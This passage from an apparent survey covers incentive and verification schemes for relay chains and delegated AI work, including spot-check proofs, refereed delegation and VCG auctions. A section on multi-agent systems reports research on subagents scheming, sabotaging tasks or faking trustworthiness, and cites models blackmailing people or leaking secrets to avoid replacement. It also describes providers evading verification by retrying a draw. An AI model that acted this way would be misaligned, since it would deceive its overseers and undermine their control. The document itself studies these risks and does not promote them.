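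Cryptographic proofs offer more certainty but require much more computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces this work by proving only part of a model's calculation. The provider first commits to its intermediate results, so it can't change them later. A random draw then determines which chunks of the calculation it must prove. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the calculation had 163 chunks. The first and last always needed proof, and the draw picked three of the other 161. The chance of catching a single false chunk among those 161 was therefore 3/161, or 1.9%. Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain if the client checks every job, and 537 times the gain if it checks one in ten. For a gain of 3, the penalty must therefore exceed about 161 in the first case and 1,610 in the second.

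The test machine needed 13.5 hours to run the model in the form that the proof requires. Committing to the results and proving the five chunks then took 21 minutes, and verifying the proof took 46 seconds. Lim and Yong work for a company that plans to use the protocol, but they state these limits plainly. They also point out that replacing a long stretch of the calculation makes many chunks false, which makes the cheating easier to catch. With eight false chunks and a draw of 20, the chance of catching it is about 66%.

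The draw must come from a source the provider can't influence. In another test, Lim and Yong derived the draw from the provider's own commitment, so the provider could keep changing its fake results until the draw missed them. With two false chunks among 25 and a draw of three, this took 1.35 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. The nominal detection rate was 23%, but a provider could bring it close to zero by retrying.

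A provider might also see that the draw has picked a false chunk and stop responding. If silence costs less than a failed check, every provider caught this way will go silent. Chen found a related problem with malformed output. A contract might treat an agent's request as harmless, and charge nothing for it, if it is too garbled for the system to process. In 45 of the 48 combinations of business values that Chen tried, this rule would make it profitable for a company to use a model that fails more often. A large enough fee for each failure removes that incentive.

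### Checking one provider against another

The client can give the same job to two providers and compare their answers instead of checking the work directly. If the answers differ, it needs to find out who is wrong without redoing the whole job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation to do this for AI models. A referee, who may be the client, compares the providers' records to find the first operation where they disagree, and reruns only that operation. If one provider is honest, the referee accepts its answer.

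The method takes at least twice as much computation in total as running the job once, but less than ten times as much. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take 10,000 times as much or more. The method works only if honest providers get results that are identical to the last bit, so the researchers wrote software that makes different graphics cards do arithmetic in the same order. The software slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 98% when answering requests.

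The guarantee protects an honest provider, but it doesn't make honesty dominant. Suppose the job costs 4, a shortcut saves 3, the fee is 10 and the penalty is 50. If the referee finds one provider wrong, the client also pays its rival a bounty of 5. Provider A's utility depends on what its rival B does.

| | B is honest | B takes the same shortcut | B cheats at an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
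| **A is honest** | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| **A takes the shortcut** | −51 | 9 | 14 |

If A and B take the same shortcut, their answers match and the referee is never called. The bounty discourages this, because A earns 11 by being honest and exposing B, but only 9 by taking the shortcut too. Without the bounty, honesty would earn 6. But if B cheats at an earlier step than A, the referee finds B's error first and accepts A's answer, so A gets the bounty and keeps the savings from its own shortcut. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that when all the providers are dishonest, one of them goes unpunished. To make honesty dominant, the client would also have to check some of the winning answers.

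### Paying the checker

Checking also takes effort, and the client may not be able to observe whether it was done. A checker that approves an answer without looking at it gives the same verdict as one that reran the job and found nothing wrong. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) allows for providers that skip steps to save effort or deliberately manipulate results, but it assumes an honest verifier. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay providers for taking part in disputes. Lin and Zhang assume that auditors don't collude with workers and treat the detection rate as a property of the checking method, so their calculation doesn't cover an auditor that skips the rerun.

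A bounty for each cheat caught stops motivating checks once cheating becomes rare. Suppose a check costs 1, always detects cheating, and earns a bounty of 50 when it finds some. Checking is worthwhile only if at least 2% of jobs are bad. If all the relays become honest, the checker loses money on every check and stops, so the relays can safely start skimping again.

The client can avoid this by planting bad answers of its own. If 2% of the answers that the checker receives are fakes, and the checker loses 50 or more whenever it approves one, checking is worth its cost of 1 even when every relay is honest. The threshold of 50 comes from the g/s rule, with a gain of 1 and a detection probability of 0.02. Checking is then a dominant strategy as long as the checker can't recognise the fakes in some easier way. The client also has to plant answers that it knows are good and penalise the checker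 for flagging them, or the checker could reject everything without looking.

The client ultimately pays for all of this through the price of the job. At Lin and Zhang's rate of 0.32 reruns a day, a worker that does 2,000 jobs a day adds about 0.016% to the computing. The client could also run the checks itself, since it suffers from a bad answer, but it would still be tempted to check less than it had promised, because the threat alone deters relays. Lin and Zhang therefore choose which jobs to check with a random number published after the worker has delivered, so anybody can work out which jobs the market should have checked. If the client also kept the penalties, it would profit from accusing honest relays, so the money should go to somebody who has no say in the verdict.

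## What holds when relays are paid only on delivery?

A client with no witness or shared log, and no way to rerun the work, can see only whether a result arrived. If it pays on delivery, forwarding is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because each relay's incentive to forward depends on how confident it is that the others will forward too.

Zhong and colleagues built a new standard around this weaker guarantee. They divide the game into a routing stage, in which nodes report their costs and the protocol chooses a path, and a forwarding stage, in which the chosen nodes carry the packets. A protocol is *cooperation-optimal* if it meets a condition in each stage:

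- In the routing stage, reporting costs truthfully is a dominant strategy for every node.
- In the forwarding stage, all packets reach the destination if the nodes follow the protocol, and following it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The routing condition depends on the forwarding condition. A node reports its cost before it has carried anything, so it has to judge each possible report by the profit it would make if forwarding went as planned. Truthful reporting is dominant in the sense that no other report would raise that profit, whatever costs the other nodes report. This guarantee does not cover a node that expects its packets to be lost further along the path.

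### Blocks, confirmations and who pays for a missing one

Corsac, the protocol that Zhong and colleagues designed to meet this standard, sends packets in blocks. When a whole block has arrived, the destination returns a short confirmation, which the relays need to claim their pay.

Digitally signing every confirmation would take a lot of computing, so Corsac uses a reversed hash chain. A hash function turns any input into a short code that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a session has up to 100 blocks. The chain starts from a secret number r₀ that the destination knows. Hashing r₀ gives r₁, hashing r₁ gives r₂, and so on up to r₁₀₀, which everybody on the path learns at the start. The destination confirms block 1 by releasing r₉₉, block 2 by releasing r₉₈, and so on.

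A relay can check r₉₉ by hashing it once and comparing the result with r₁₀₀. It can't forge r₉₈, because it would have to reverse the hash function. It needs to keep only the latest value. A relay that holds r₆₀ can prove that the destination confirmed 40 blocks, because hashing r₆₀ 40 times gives r₁₀₀.

These confirmations are evidence of delivery at the far end, so they don't help A if B drops the task. They also let the paying side cheat. The source and the destination both want the traffic to get through, and they could accept the last block and then withhold its confirmation. The temptation is even clearer in the relay chain, because the client both sends the task and receives the result, so it could take the result and deny receiving it.

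Corsac charges the source for an unconfirmed block but pays the relays nothing for it. With two relays at 10 each, the source pays 20 whether or not a confirmation appears, so withholding the confirmation saves it nothing. The relays get their 20 only if the block arrives, so they can't profit by dropping it. If they were paid either way, Corsac would have the same problem as payment in advance.

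The unclaimed 20 has to go to somebody outside the exchange, like the fines in Holmstrom's teams. So when a relay crashes, an honest source pays for a block that nobody delivered. Smaller blocks limit this loss but require more confirmations. The rule also leaves the source indifferent about confirming the final block, so Corsac relies on the source having the slight goodwill that Shneidman and Parkes assume.

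### The proof, starting from the last relay

The proof that forwarding is an equilibrium uses *backward induction*, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first. Relays 1 to n forward a block in order along the path. Relay i spends cᵢ to forward the block and receives pᵢ if the destination confirms it. The proof assumes that the links work, the destination confirms what it receives, and pᵢ is greater than cᵢ for every relay.

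1. Suppose the block has reached relay n. If relay n forwards it, the destination confirms it and the relay gains pₙ − cₙ, which is positive. If relay n drops it, the relay gets 0. It therefore forwards.
2. Suppose the block has reached relay n − 1. That relay can predict that relay n will forward, so it compares pₙ₋₁ − cₙ₋₁ with 0 and also forwards.
3. The same comparison applies to each earlier relay, back to relay 1.
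4. If there are several blocks, begin with the last one. Every relay forwards it, whatever happened before. Dropping an earlier block can't improve on that, and costs the relay pᵢ − cᵢ immediately.

No relay can gain by deviating at any point, so forwarding is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The impossibility theorem still holds, because relay n − 1's choice depends on what it expects relay n to do.

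Payment must exceed cost for each relay separately. For example, ten relays might receive 10 each, with a cost of 4 for the first nine and 12 for the last. The total payment of 100 covers the total cost of 48, but the last relay would lose 2 by forwarding, so it drops the block. The ninth relay foresees this and drops it too, and so on back to the first relay, which refuses to send anything. Corsac prevents this in its routing stage by setting each relay's payment no lower than its reported cost.

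### How much doubt a relay can afford

Backward induction assumes that every later relay will cooperate. In practice, A can only estimate the probability of delivery, and with a fee of 10 and a cost of 4, it should forward only if that estimate is at least 0.4.

A long chain uses up that margin quickly. Suppose A thinks that each later relay will comply with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With eight later relays, the chance that all comply is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and A expects to gain 0.30 by forwarding. With nine, the chance falls to 0.39 and A expects to lose 0.13, so it should not forward.

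| Probability that each later relay complies | Most later relays that A can accept |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 91 |

The ninth relay only slightly lowers the chance that a task A sends will get through, to 39%. But it also makes A expect a small loss, so A sends nothing and the task never gets through. A client that understood the problem could solve it by raising A's fee from 10 to 10.33. Each further relay would raise the necessary fee by another 11%, so a chain with 20 later relays would need a fee of about 33.

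This result also depends on the relays failing independently. If all nine later relays use the same cloud service and fail only when it does, the chance of delivery is 0.9 however many there are, and A should forward. The shared weakness, which engineers usually try to avoid, makes delivery more likely here than independent failures would.

A also has to consider what B believes, because B will drop the task if it is pessimistic about the relays after it, even if all of them would have forwarded it. A's estimate of 0.9 for B has to account for the chance of such pessimism.

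### The smallest fee that works on unreliable links

Corsac's proof assumes that a forwarded block arrives. Feldman and colleagues let each link lose a packet with probability k, and ask how little a client can pay. They treat the client as a *principal*, a party that hires others to act for it, and the relays as its *agents*. The client can't see what the relays do, which economists call *hidden action* or *moral hazard*. It knows the path and the costs, and makes each relay a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The client and the relays care only about their average payoffs.

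Consider a relay with m links between it and the final result, and suppose that the later relays forward. If it drops the task, it gets 0. If it forwards, it spends c and earns the success fee s with probability (1 − k)ᵐ. Forwarding is at least as good when

(1 − k)ᵐ s − c ≥ 0, or s ≥ c/(1 − k)ᵐ.

The smallest fee is the cost divided by the probability that the remaining links all work. In the two-relay chain, three links remain when A has the task: A to B, B to the specialist, and the specialist back to the client. If each works with probability 0.9, all three work with probability 0.729, and A's fee is 4/0.729, or about 5.49. B has only two links ahead of it, so its fee is lower, at 4/0.81, or about 4.94.

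These fees exactly cover the relays' average costs. Suppose the link from the client to A also works with probability 0.9. A then receives the task and spends 4 in nine runs out of ten, for an average cost of 3.60. All four links work 65.6% of the time, so A's fee of 5.49 also averages 3.60 per run. No relay would accept less than its average cost, so the client couldn't pay less even if it saw everything.

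The cheapest contract works only if the relays are certain of one another. If A believes that B will comply with probability q, A's expected profit from forwarding is 0.729 × 5.49 × q − 4, or about 4q − 4, which is negative unless A is certain of B. The client can make forwarding worthwhile despite some doubt by paying more. With a fee of 10, A would forward as long as q was at least 0.55.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperative equilibrium isn't the only one, and suggest looking for schemes that would make it unique, such as penalties imposed by the next relay. Other equilibria exist partly because a relay paid the minimum fee breaks even whether it forwards or drops. A small premium for each relay would break those ties and leave forwarding as the only subgame-perfect outcome, but mutual dropping would still be a Nash equilibrium, as it is in the two-relay chain with fees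 of 10.

They also prove that a client should prefer shorter paths when the total cost and the chance of delivery are equal. Their example compares two relays that cost 1.5 each with three that cost 1 each, on links chosen so that about one packet in eight gets through either way. They report expected payments of 0.948 and 1.313, but their formula gives 1.125 and 1.160, so the shorter path is only about 3% cheaper.

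### Letting each relay hire the next

With *direct* contracts, the client pays A and B separately, so it has to know who they are and be able to reach them. With *recursive* contracts, the client makes a deal only with A, and A makes a deal with B. The restaurant's arrangement is often recursive, since it may never learn which other agents a supplier's agent has called.

Feldman and colleagues calculate recursive fees starting with the last relay. A has to promise B 4.94 on delivery. A also needs 5.49 for itself, so the client promises A 10.43, which is the sum of the two direct fees. They prove that direct and recursive fees always have the same expected total when the costs are known. A can't profit by offering B only 3, because B would then drop the task and A would lose its own fee. To calculate the 10.43, the client needs to know how many relays there are and what each one's work costs,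 but not B's identity.

Recursive contracts may fail if the client doesn't know the relays' costs. Payments that encourage relays to report their costs honestly usually exceed those costs. Suppose the client promises B 7 when B reports its cost, but A is the one who pays B. A knows that B will forward for 4.94, so it can offer that and keep the other 2.06. If B expects this, it has less reason to report its cost honestly. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether any recursive contract solves this problem.

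### What checking every hop would add

Paying each relay for arrival at the next hop makes forwarding a dominant strategy but leaves the client's average bill unchanged. On these links, the fee for each relay would be 4/0.9, or about 4.44. *Hidden-Action in Network Routing* (Feldman, Chuang and colleagues, 2007) states the result more cautiously, saying that whether monitoring helps the client or the whole system can depend on the network's layout.

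This comparison assumes that all the relays would have forwarded even without checks. If A thinks there is a one in ten chance that B will drop the task, A won't forward for a fee of 5.49 paid on final delivery, but it will still forward for a fee of 4.44 paid on arrival at B. The checks are useful in cases like this, which the equilibrium comparison leaves out.

### When careless work sometimes succeeds

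A dropped task always fails, but a relay that works carelessly may still produce a good result and be paid. In Feldman and colleagues' second model, low effort only makes success less likely. Suppose A and B each get their part right 90% of the time if careful and 60% if careless, and that care costs 4. The result is then good 81% of the time if both are careful and 54% if only A is careless.

A's care therefore adds 27 percentage points to the chance of success. Since care costs A 4, a good result must pay A at least 4/0.27, or 14.81, more than a bad one to make care worthwhile. The client can create this gap with a fee of 6.81 for a good result and a fine of 8 for a bad one, and A then breaks even on average. If the client can't fine A, it has to pay the whole 14.81 as a fee, and A then expects to receive 12 for work that costs it 4.

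Feldman and colleagues prove that whenever the contract rules out negative payments, the client pays more than the relays' costs. If the contract uses fines instead, a careful A still pays 8 in 19% of cases, often for B's mistakes, and needs enough money to cover the fines. The client may prefer to give incentives to only some of the relays and accept careless work from the rest. It should then give them to the relays closest to the destination, whose expected payments are lowest.

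*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an AI agent with a wider choice of shortcuts. The agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to spend. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model generates and its user pays for. The client sees only the quality of the answer and pays the agent a fixed share α of the answer's value. Each extra token improves the answer less than the one before, and quality can't exceed a ceiling M that depends on the model. Each model also has an activation threshold τ, the share below which it isn't worth running. Above that share, the agent's best choice of tokens gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α).

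Suppose an agent can use a cheap model with a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.05, or a better one with a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.10. The agent switches to the better model when its share reaches about 0.416. Below that point, a bigger share only buys more tokens from the cheap model. If the client settles for the cheap model, its best offer is 0.22, which leaves it with 36 points of value after paying the agent. If it offers 0.416, quality jumps to 68 and the client keeps 40. If it offers slightly less than 0.416, it keeps only 31, because it pays nearly as much but still gets the cheap model. A client that underestimates the switching point can therefore do worse than one that settles for the cheap model.

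Sreenivas and Larson measured quality curves for six pairs of models whose parameters are public, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then had simple trial-and-error algorithms play the client and the agent, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts. The test supports the calculation more than any claim about AI agents' motives, because the language models supplied only the curves. It also has a single agent, which doesn't have to account for what the next one will do.

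### AI subagents as hired workers

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies the hidden-action account to subagents, the language-model agents to which a supervising agent delegates parts of a job. The supervisor combines their outputs but sees little of how they produced them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so whatever a subagent reads stays private unless the subagent passes it on. Nobody can reliably infer a model's plans from its parameters, and the model may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. A human supervisor gains nothing by delegating if checking every step takes longer than doing the job. A supervising model can run for longer, but it would have to fit every subagent's records into its own limited context.

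The paper distinguishes hidden action, which takes place after the supervisor assigns the task, from *adverse selection*, in which an agent conceals beforehand what kind of agent it is. It applies both ideas to *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal doesn't share. Hidden action includes a subagent quietly sabotaging its current task, and adverse selection includes one that behaves well until it is trusted, then abuses that trust. Payment on delivery can discourage the sabotage, but the trust-building needs a different remedy, such as tests that tell reliable agents from those that only look reliable.

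The paper illustrates payment by results with the owner of a gold mine who can't see how hard an employee works. A find is worth either 2,000 or 500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one in three to two in three. With a fixed wage the employee slacks, and the owner expects to make 1,000. A bonus of 100 for the larger find is enough to make the employee work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about 1,433. The calculation is correct, but the example has only one employee, so it leaves out the main weakness of payment on delivery in a chain.

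The paper contains no experiments. Its evidence that subagents might have conflicting goals comes from other studies, most of which involve models deceiving people rather than other models. For example, it cites an Anthropic study in which models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results make a conflict of goals plausible, but they don't establish that a subagent would skip work to save tokens, or that a reward for success would stop it from doing so.

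The paper doesn't settle whether subagents are rational enough for contracts to work, either. It answers the objection that they aren't by pointing out that developers train language models to optimise an objective. But it also argues that training rewards have failed to prevent models from developing goals of self-preservation. If training doesn't determine a subagent's goals, the supervisor can't know what to offer it on delivery. The paper acknowledges that a contract is ill-defined for a language model, and tentatively suggests treating the model's public release as the start of the contract.

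*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its game, an agent can do a small job for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay to find a danger that threatens the next agent. If it finds the danger and warns the next agent, the team earns a total reward of 1. Malenfant scripted the next agent's behavior and varied the price of the information and the first agent's share of the team reward. If the information costs 0.10, the first agent earns more by helping only when its share is above 45%.

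GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the small job to helping at almost exactly the share the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013. The errors for Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.024 and 0.030. But Opus also paid for the information in 46.3% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and Fable 5 did in 97.9%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes put the other agent's safety ahead of their own reward. A client that offered these models a share of the result could get more help than it had paid for. But the scripted partner always did its part, so this test doesn't show how the models would act if they doubted the next agent, as A doubts B.

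## Can relays be paid so that they state their true costs?

Before forwarding begins, the client has to choose a chain of relays. It wants the cheapest one, but only each relay knows what its own link costs, and a relay that is paid whatever it asks will ask for more than its cost. Unlike forwarding, stating true costs in this routing stage can be made a dominant strategy, because the client needs no evidence of hidden conduct. It sees every relay's claim and can work out both the chain and the payments from the claims alone.

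### A price that the relay's own claim does not set

Zhong and colleagues use a small network to show how this works. A packet can go from the client through relay A and then relay B to its destination. The client's cost of sending it is 4, A's is 1 and B's is 4, for a total of 9. The only other path costs 12 and uses neither relay.

Suppose the client paid each relay the cost it claimed. If B claimed its true cost, A could claim almost 4 and still be on the cheaper path. If A claimed its true cost, B could claim almost 7. But if both did this, their path would seem to cost nearly 15 and they would lose the job. Each therefore has to guess how much of the gap of 3 the other will try to take. The agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) face a similar problem, because each has to learn both what a step in a workflow is worth to it and what fraction of that value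 to bid.

The VCG payment, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, removes the guesswork:

payment to a relay = cost of the best path without it − cost of the chosen path excluding its own link.

A is paid 12 − (4 + 4) = 4, and B is paid 12 − (4 + 1) = 7. A's claim determines whether A gets the job, but not how much A is paid for it. A gets the job if it claims less than 4. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, call this limit the threshold bid, the highest bid that still wins.

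The table shows A's profit for two possible true costs, assuming that it forwards the packet if it gets the job.

| | A claims 1 | A claims 3 | A claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's true cost is 1** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **A's true cost is 6** | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If A's cost is 1 and it claims 6, it loses a job that would have earned it 3. If its cost is 6 and it understates that cost to win the job, it is paid only 4. The same holds for any threshold T and any cost c. A earns T − c if it gets the job and 0 otherwise, so it wants the job when c is below T. A truthful claim gets it the job in exactly those cases. T depends on what the others claim, but A doesn't need to know whether those claims are true.

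Stating the true cost is only weakly dominant, because A earns 3 whether it claims 1 or 3. The proof also covers only relays that lie alone. A and B could profit by understating their costs together, because each unit that one relay takes off its claim adds a unit to the other's payment. Finally, the proof assumes that each relay has a fixed cost to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG payments fail for language-model agents whose preferences change with their prompts.

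### What honesty costs the client

A and B receive 11 for work that costs them 5. Each is paid its own cost plus 3, the difference in cost between the two paths, so the client pays that difference twice. The client also has its own cost of 4, so it spends 15 in total, which is more than the rival path costs.

If the client switched to the rival path whenever the payments came out too high, A would have a reason to overstate its cost. A higher claim from A lowers B's payment, and with it the client's bill, so overstating could help A keep the job.

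The premium grows with the length of the chain. Suppose ten relays have costs of 1 each, and a path that shares none of them costs 11. Each relay is paid 11 minus the other nine relays' costs, which is 2. The client therefore pays 20 for work that costs 10, even though the alternative path costs only 10% more. *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) called such premiums unacceptably high and asked whether another truthful mechanism could avoid them.

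Elkind and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism can avoid overpaying in every case. Suppose there are two separate paths of ten relays, and each relay claims 1. If one relay on each path raises its claim to 2, there are 100 possible contests, and one path loses each. Each path has ten raised versions, so 20 versions share the 100 losses, and at least one version loses five or more times. Suppose that version, which costs 11, competes against the other path with all ten relays claiming 1. The other path wins, and any one of at least five of its relays could have claimed 2 and still won. A truthful mechanism has to pay winners their threshold bids, so those five get at least 2 each and the rest get at least 1. The total is at least 15, so the client can avoid at most half of the VCG premium here.

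Overpayment is lower on average than in the worst case. For several natural distributions of costs, Elkind and colleagues found that VCG pays about √n times the true cost, where n is the number of links, while the best mechanism pays at most a multiple logarithmic in n. Stating true costs is still a dominant strategy under that mechanism, but the client has to know the distribution of each relay's costs in advance, and the mechanism doesn't always choose the cheapest path.

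A client could also pay the winners what they ask, though stating true costs would then no longer be a dominant strategy. *First-Price Path Auctions* proves that the equilibria it studies cost essentially no more than VCG and often much less. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, if the rival path asked for its cost, A and B would have to ask for a total of less than 8 to win, whereas VCG pays them 11. But the bidders may never reach an equilibrium, because a losing bidder that doesn't know the others' costs may refuse to lower its price first.

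Somebody has to fund the premium. If delivery is worth 13 to the client and the chain costs 9, the chain is worth using. But the client would have to pay 15 under VCG, so it would refuse unless somebody else contributed at least 2.

A relay with no substitute causes a worse problem. If every path goes through B, there is no "best path without it", so the formula gives no price. The client can instead set a maximum before it hears B's claim. For example, it could pay B 8 if B claims 8 or less, and otherwise buy nothing. B still has no reason to lie, but if B's true cost is 9, the client loses the delivery even if it would have paid 20.

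### When a neighbour helps to measure the cost

In a radio network, relay A's cost depends on how much power it needs to reach relay B, and only B can measure how strongly A's signal arrives. The cost calculated for A's link therefore depends on what both relays report. Zhong and colleagues show that reporting honestly is then no longer a dominant strategy under VCG.

Suppose A claims 6 for the link that costs it 1. The path then appears to cost 14, so it loses to the rival path and B earns nothing. But B can exaggerate the strength of A's signal to push the claim down to 2. The path then appears to cost 10 and wins. B gets 12 − (4 + 2) = 6 and spends 4 on the job, so it gains 2 by lying. B's best report therefore depends on what A does.

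Corsac removes this option by having A send test signals at different power levels, each containing A's stated cost for that level, encrypted so that only the destination can read it. B passes on the signals it receives, and the destination uses them to find the cheapest level that reaches B. B can't change A's stated cost or produce a weaker signal that never reached it. B could withhold some signals, but that would make A's link look more expensive, which would reduce B's own payment or lose it the job. Each relay therefore controls only its own cost claim, and the VCG payment already gives it an incentive to state that cost truthfully.

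### Prices for every route on the Internet

*A BGP-based mechanism for lowest-cost routing* (Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2005) applies VCG payments to the networks that make up the Internet. Each network belongs to a separate organisation, such as an Internet provider, and the networks exchange route information through a system called BGP. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that if traffic always takes the cheapest path and a network that carries no traffic is paid nothing, VCG payments are the only ones that make reporting its true cost a dominant strategy for each network.

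What a network is paid per packet depends on the route as well as on its own cost. In the paper's example, network D has a cost of 1. On one route, the cheapest path costs 3 and the best path without D costs 5, so D is paid 1 + (5 − 3) = 3 per packet. On another route, those paths cost 1 and 9, so D is paid 1 + (9 − 1) = 9 for the same work.

The networks can calculate these prices themselves, without a central office. Each network already tells its neighbours about the cheapest paths it has found, and it can add prices to the same messages. Every price starts at infinity. A network lowers a relay's price when a neighbour's message reveals a cheaper path that avoids that relay, and stops when no further reduction is possible. On a map of the real Internet, this would take at most 11 rounds of messages, compared with 8 to find the paths alone. But the networks that calculate the prices also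 receive the payments, and Feigenbaum and colleagues leave open how to stop them from tampering with the results without adding substantial new infrastructure.

To estimate the overpayment, Feigenbaum and colleagues gave 5,773 networks a cost of 1 each. The average price was 1.44 and the highest was 9. In 64% of cases the price was exactly 1, because another path cost no more. These low prices are encouraging, but equal costs make such ties unusually common. The sample also excluded 3,334 networks to ensure that every relay had a substitute. They expect unequal costs to produce similarly low overpayments, and conjecture that very high prices wouldn't last because they would tempt competitors to build new links.

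### An honest relay can still drop the task

Getting relays to report their costs truthfully does not ensure that they forward packets. If the client paid A its 4 in advance, A would still gain by dropping the packet. In the simplest accounting method that Feigenbaum and colleagues describe, the sender credits every relay on the path whenever it sends a packet, so a relay would be paid even if it dropped the packet.

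Corsac therefore makes its VCG payments only for confirmed deliveries. A premium over a relay's cost can then make forwarding worthwhile even when the relay is unsure of delivery. With a payment of 4 and a cost of 1, A does better by forwarding as long as it thinks the chance of delivery is above 25%. But the premium depends on the cost of the rival path, not on B's reliability. If the rival path cost 9.1 instead of 12, A would be paid only 1.1 and would have to be about 91% sure of delivery to gain by forwarding.

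Choosing relays by cost can favour those that do poor work. Suppose a careful relay would spend 6 on a task and a careless one would spend 2. If both state their costs truthfully, the careless one wins. The client has to exclude such relays beforehand or check their work, because the auction compares only costs.

### Auctions among language-model agents

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG payments to an open market where clients send requests to language-model agents. The clients may be agents at an earlier stage of a workflow. An agent can store its intermediate calculations from text it has already processed, so a follow-up question costs less if it goes to the same agent. A trusted hub predicts the cost, speed and quality of every possible match between requests and agents, then chooses the matches with the greatest total value after costs.

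Each client pays the agent's cost plus the value the other clients lose because of its request. Suppose two clients want to use an agent that can handle only one request, at a cost of 4. The answer is worth 10 to the first client and 7 to the second. The first client gets the agent and pays 7, which is the cost of 4 plus the 3 that the second would have gained. It can't lower this price by understating its value, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for the clients.

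The theorem in *IEMAS* covers only clients' reports of their own values and assumes that the agents are truthful, although the abstract claims truthful reporting of capabilities. The hub calculates each agent's cost by multiplying its token count by its listed prices. IEMAS thus avoids the problem in A and B, where only the relay knows its cost.

This assumption also keeps the hub from running a deficit. The client pays 7, the agent gets 4, and the hub keeps 3. If the agent alone knew its cost, it would need a VCG payment too. The clients would get nothing without the agent, so that payment would be its cost of 4 plus the 6 of net value it makes possible, or 10. The client would still pay 7, leaving the hub 3 short. Liu and colleagues cite Green and Laffont's theorem that no mechanism can in general be truthful, efficient, free of deficits and acceptable to every participant.

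Liu and colleagues tested IEMAS in simulations with small Llama and Qwen models. On CoQA, a set of question-and-answer conversations, agents could reuse 80.2% of the earlier calculations, compared with 53.1% under the best of five other routing methods. They report that IEMAS cut costs by about 35%, but this compares its cost of 6.944 with a method that cost 10.507. Compared with another method that cost 9.527, IEMAS saved 27%. On QuAC, which has longer texts, one other method was slightly cheaper than IEMAS.

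These savings come from sending conversations back to the same agents, which a single company could do without an auction. The evidence about incentives comes from a separate 100-round simulation, in which honest bidders earned more than those that always bid high, always bid low, or bid at random. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that honesty beats every dishonest strategy, because the simulation tested only three.

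STAR comes closer to the relay problem because it treats each provider's true cost as known only to that provider. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (by a different Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for a user who must choose a model provider for each task in a connected workflow. Each provider reports its cost per unit of work, and STAR assigns the tasks. The choices affect one another because a new provider has to process text that the previous one could have reused.

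Under STAR's rule, a provider never gets more work by raising its claim, so each unit of work can be paid for at the highest claim at which the provider would still get it. Suppose a provider gets three units if it claims up to 2, one unit if it claims between 2 and 5, and none above that. If its true cost is 1 per unit, an honest claim earns it 2 for each of two units and 5 for the third, for a total of 9 and a profit of 6. If it claimed 3, it would get one unit, receive 5, and make a profit of 4. Claiming the true cost is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the VCG example, and the payment always covers an honest provider's cost.

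STAR is also designed to reduce overpayment by using the user's estimates of providers' costs. Suppose one provider's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, another's anywhere from 6 to 16, and the second claims 8. VCG would pay the first provider 8 whenever its cost was below 8. Under STAR, the first provider gets the job only if its cost is below 5, and is then paid 5. If its cost is 7, the more expensive second provider gets the job and is paid 10, but the savings in other cases lower the average bill. If the user's estimates are wrong, the user may pay more than necessary, but reporting true costs is still a dominant strategy.

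A provider might not know its own cost, however, because it can't always predict how much work a task will take. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) drops the assumption that providers know their costs, and proposes payments that approach the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers as the user gains experience.

STAR also assumes that everybody can see how much work each provider does. The overcharging gateway that Lin and colleagues found shows why bills need checking too. A provider could state its true cost per token and still profit by billing for tokens it never processed.

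## What stops relays from altering the messages they carry?

In the Internet routing mechanism of Feigenbaum and colleagues, the networks calculate the VCG prices themselves. A network that wants a different result can alter a message it relays or do its part of the calculation wrongly.

*Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) gives a deliberately silly example in which two people who want the same car run a VCG auction between themselves. One sends an honest bid to the other, who changes the last step of the program so that she wins, then ends the auction. Honesty would have been a dominant strategy if an auctioneer had collected the bids, but here the first bidder loses the car whatever he bids. Shneidman therefore looks for the strongest guarantee that is still possible without an auctioneer.

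### Three properties of a faithful protocol

Shneidman and Parkes distinguish three kinds of action (revealing private information, passing messages and computing) according to what a deviation can achieve. A relay that reports a false cost can only cause an outcome that would be correct for some other cost. If it computes falsely, it can cause outcomes that no cost report would produce, such as traffic that uses a relay without paying it.

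Anyone with the same inputs can repeat a relay's calculation, and anyone with the original message can compare it with the copy the relay passed on. But nobody can recalculate a relay's private cost, as Shneidman points out. Checks can therefore detect false calculations and altered messages, while honest cost reports need a payment rule such as VCG.

Each kind of action has a matching property. A protocol is

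- *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by departing from the protocol when it reveals private information,
- *communication compatible* if no participant gains by departing from it when passing messages,
- *algorithm compatible* if no participant gains by departing from it when computing.

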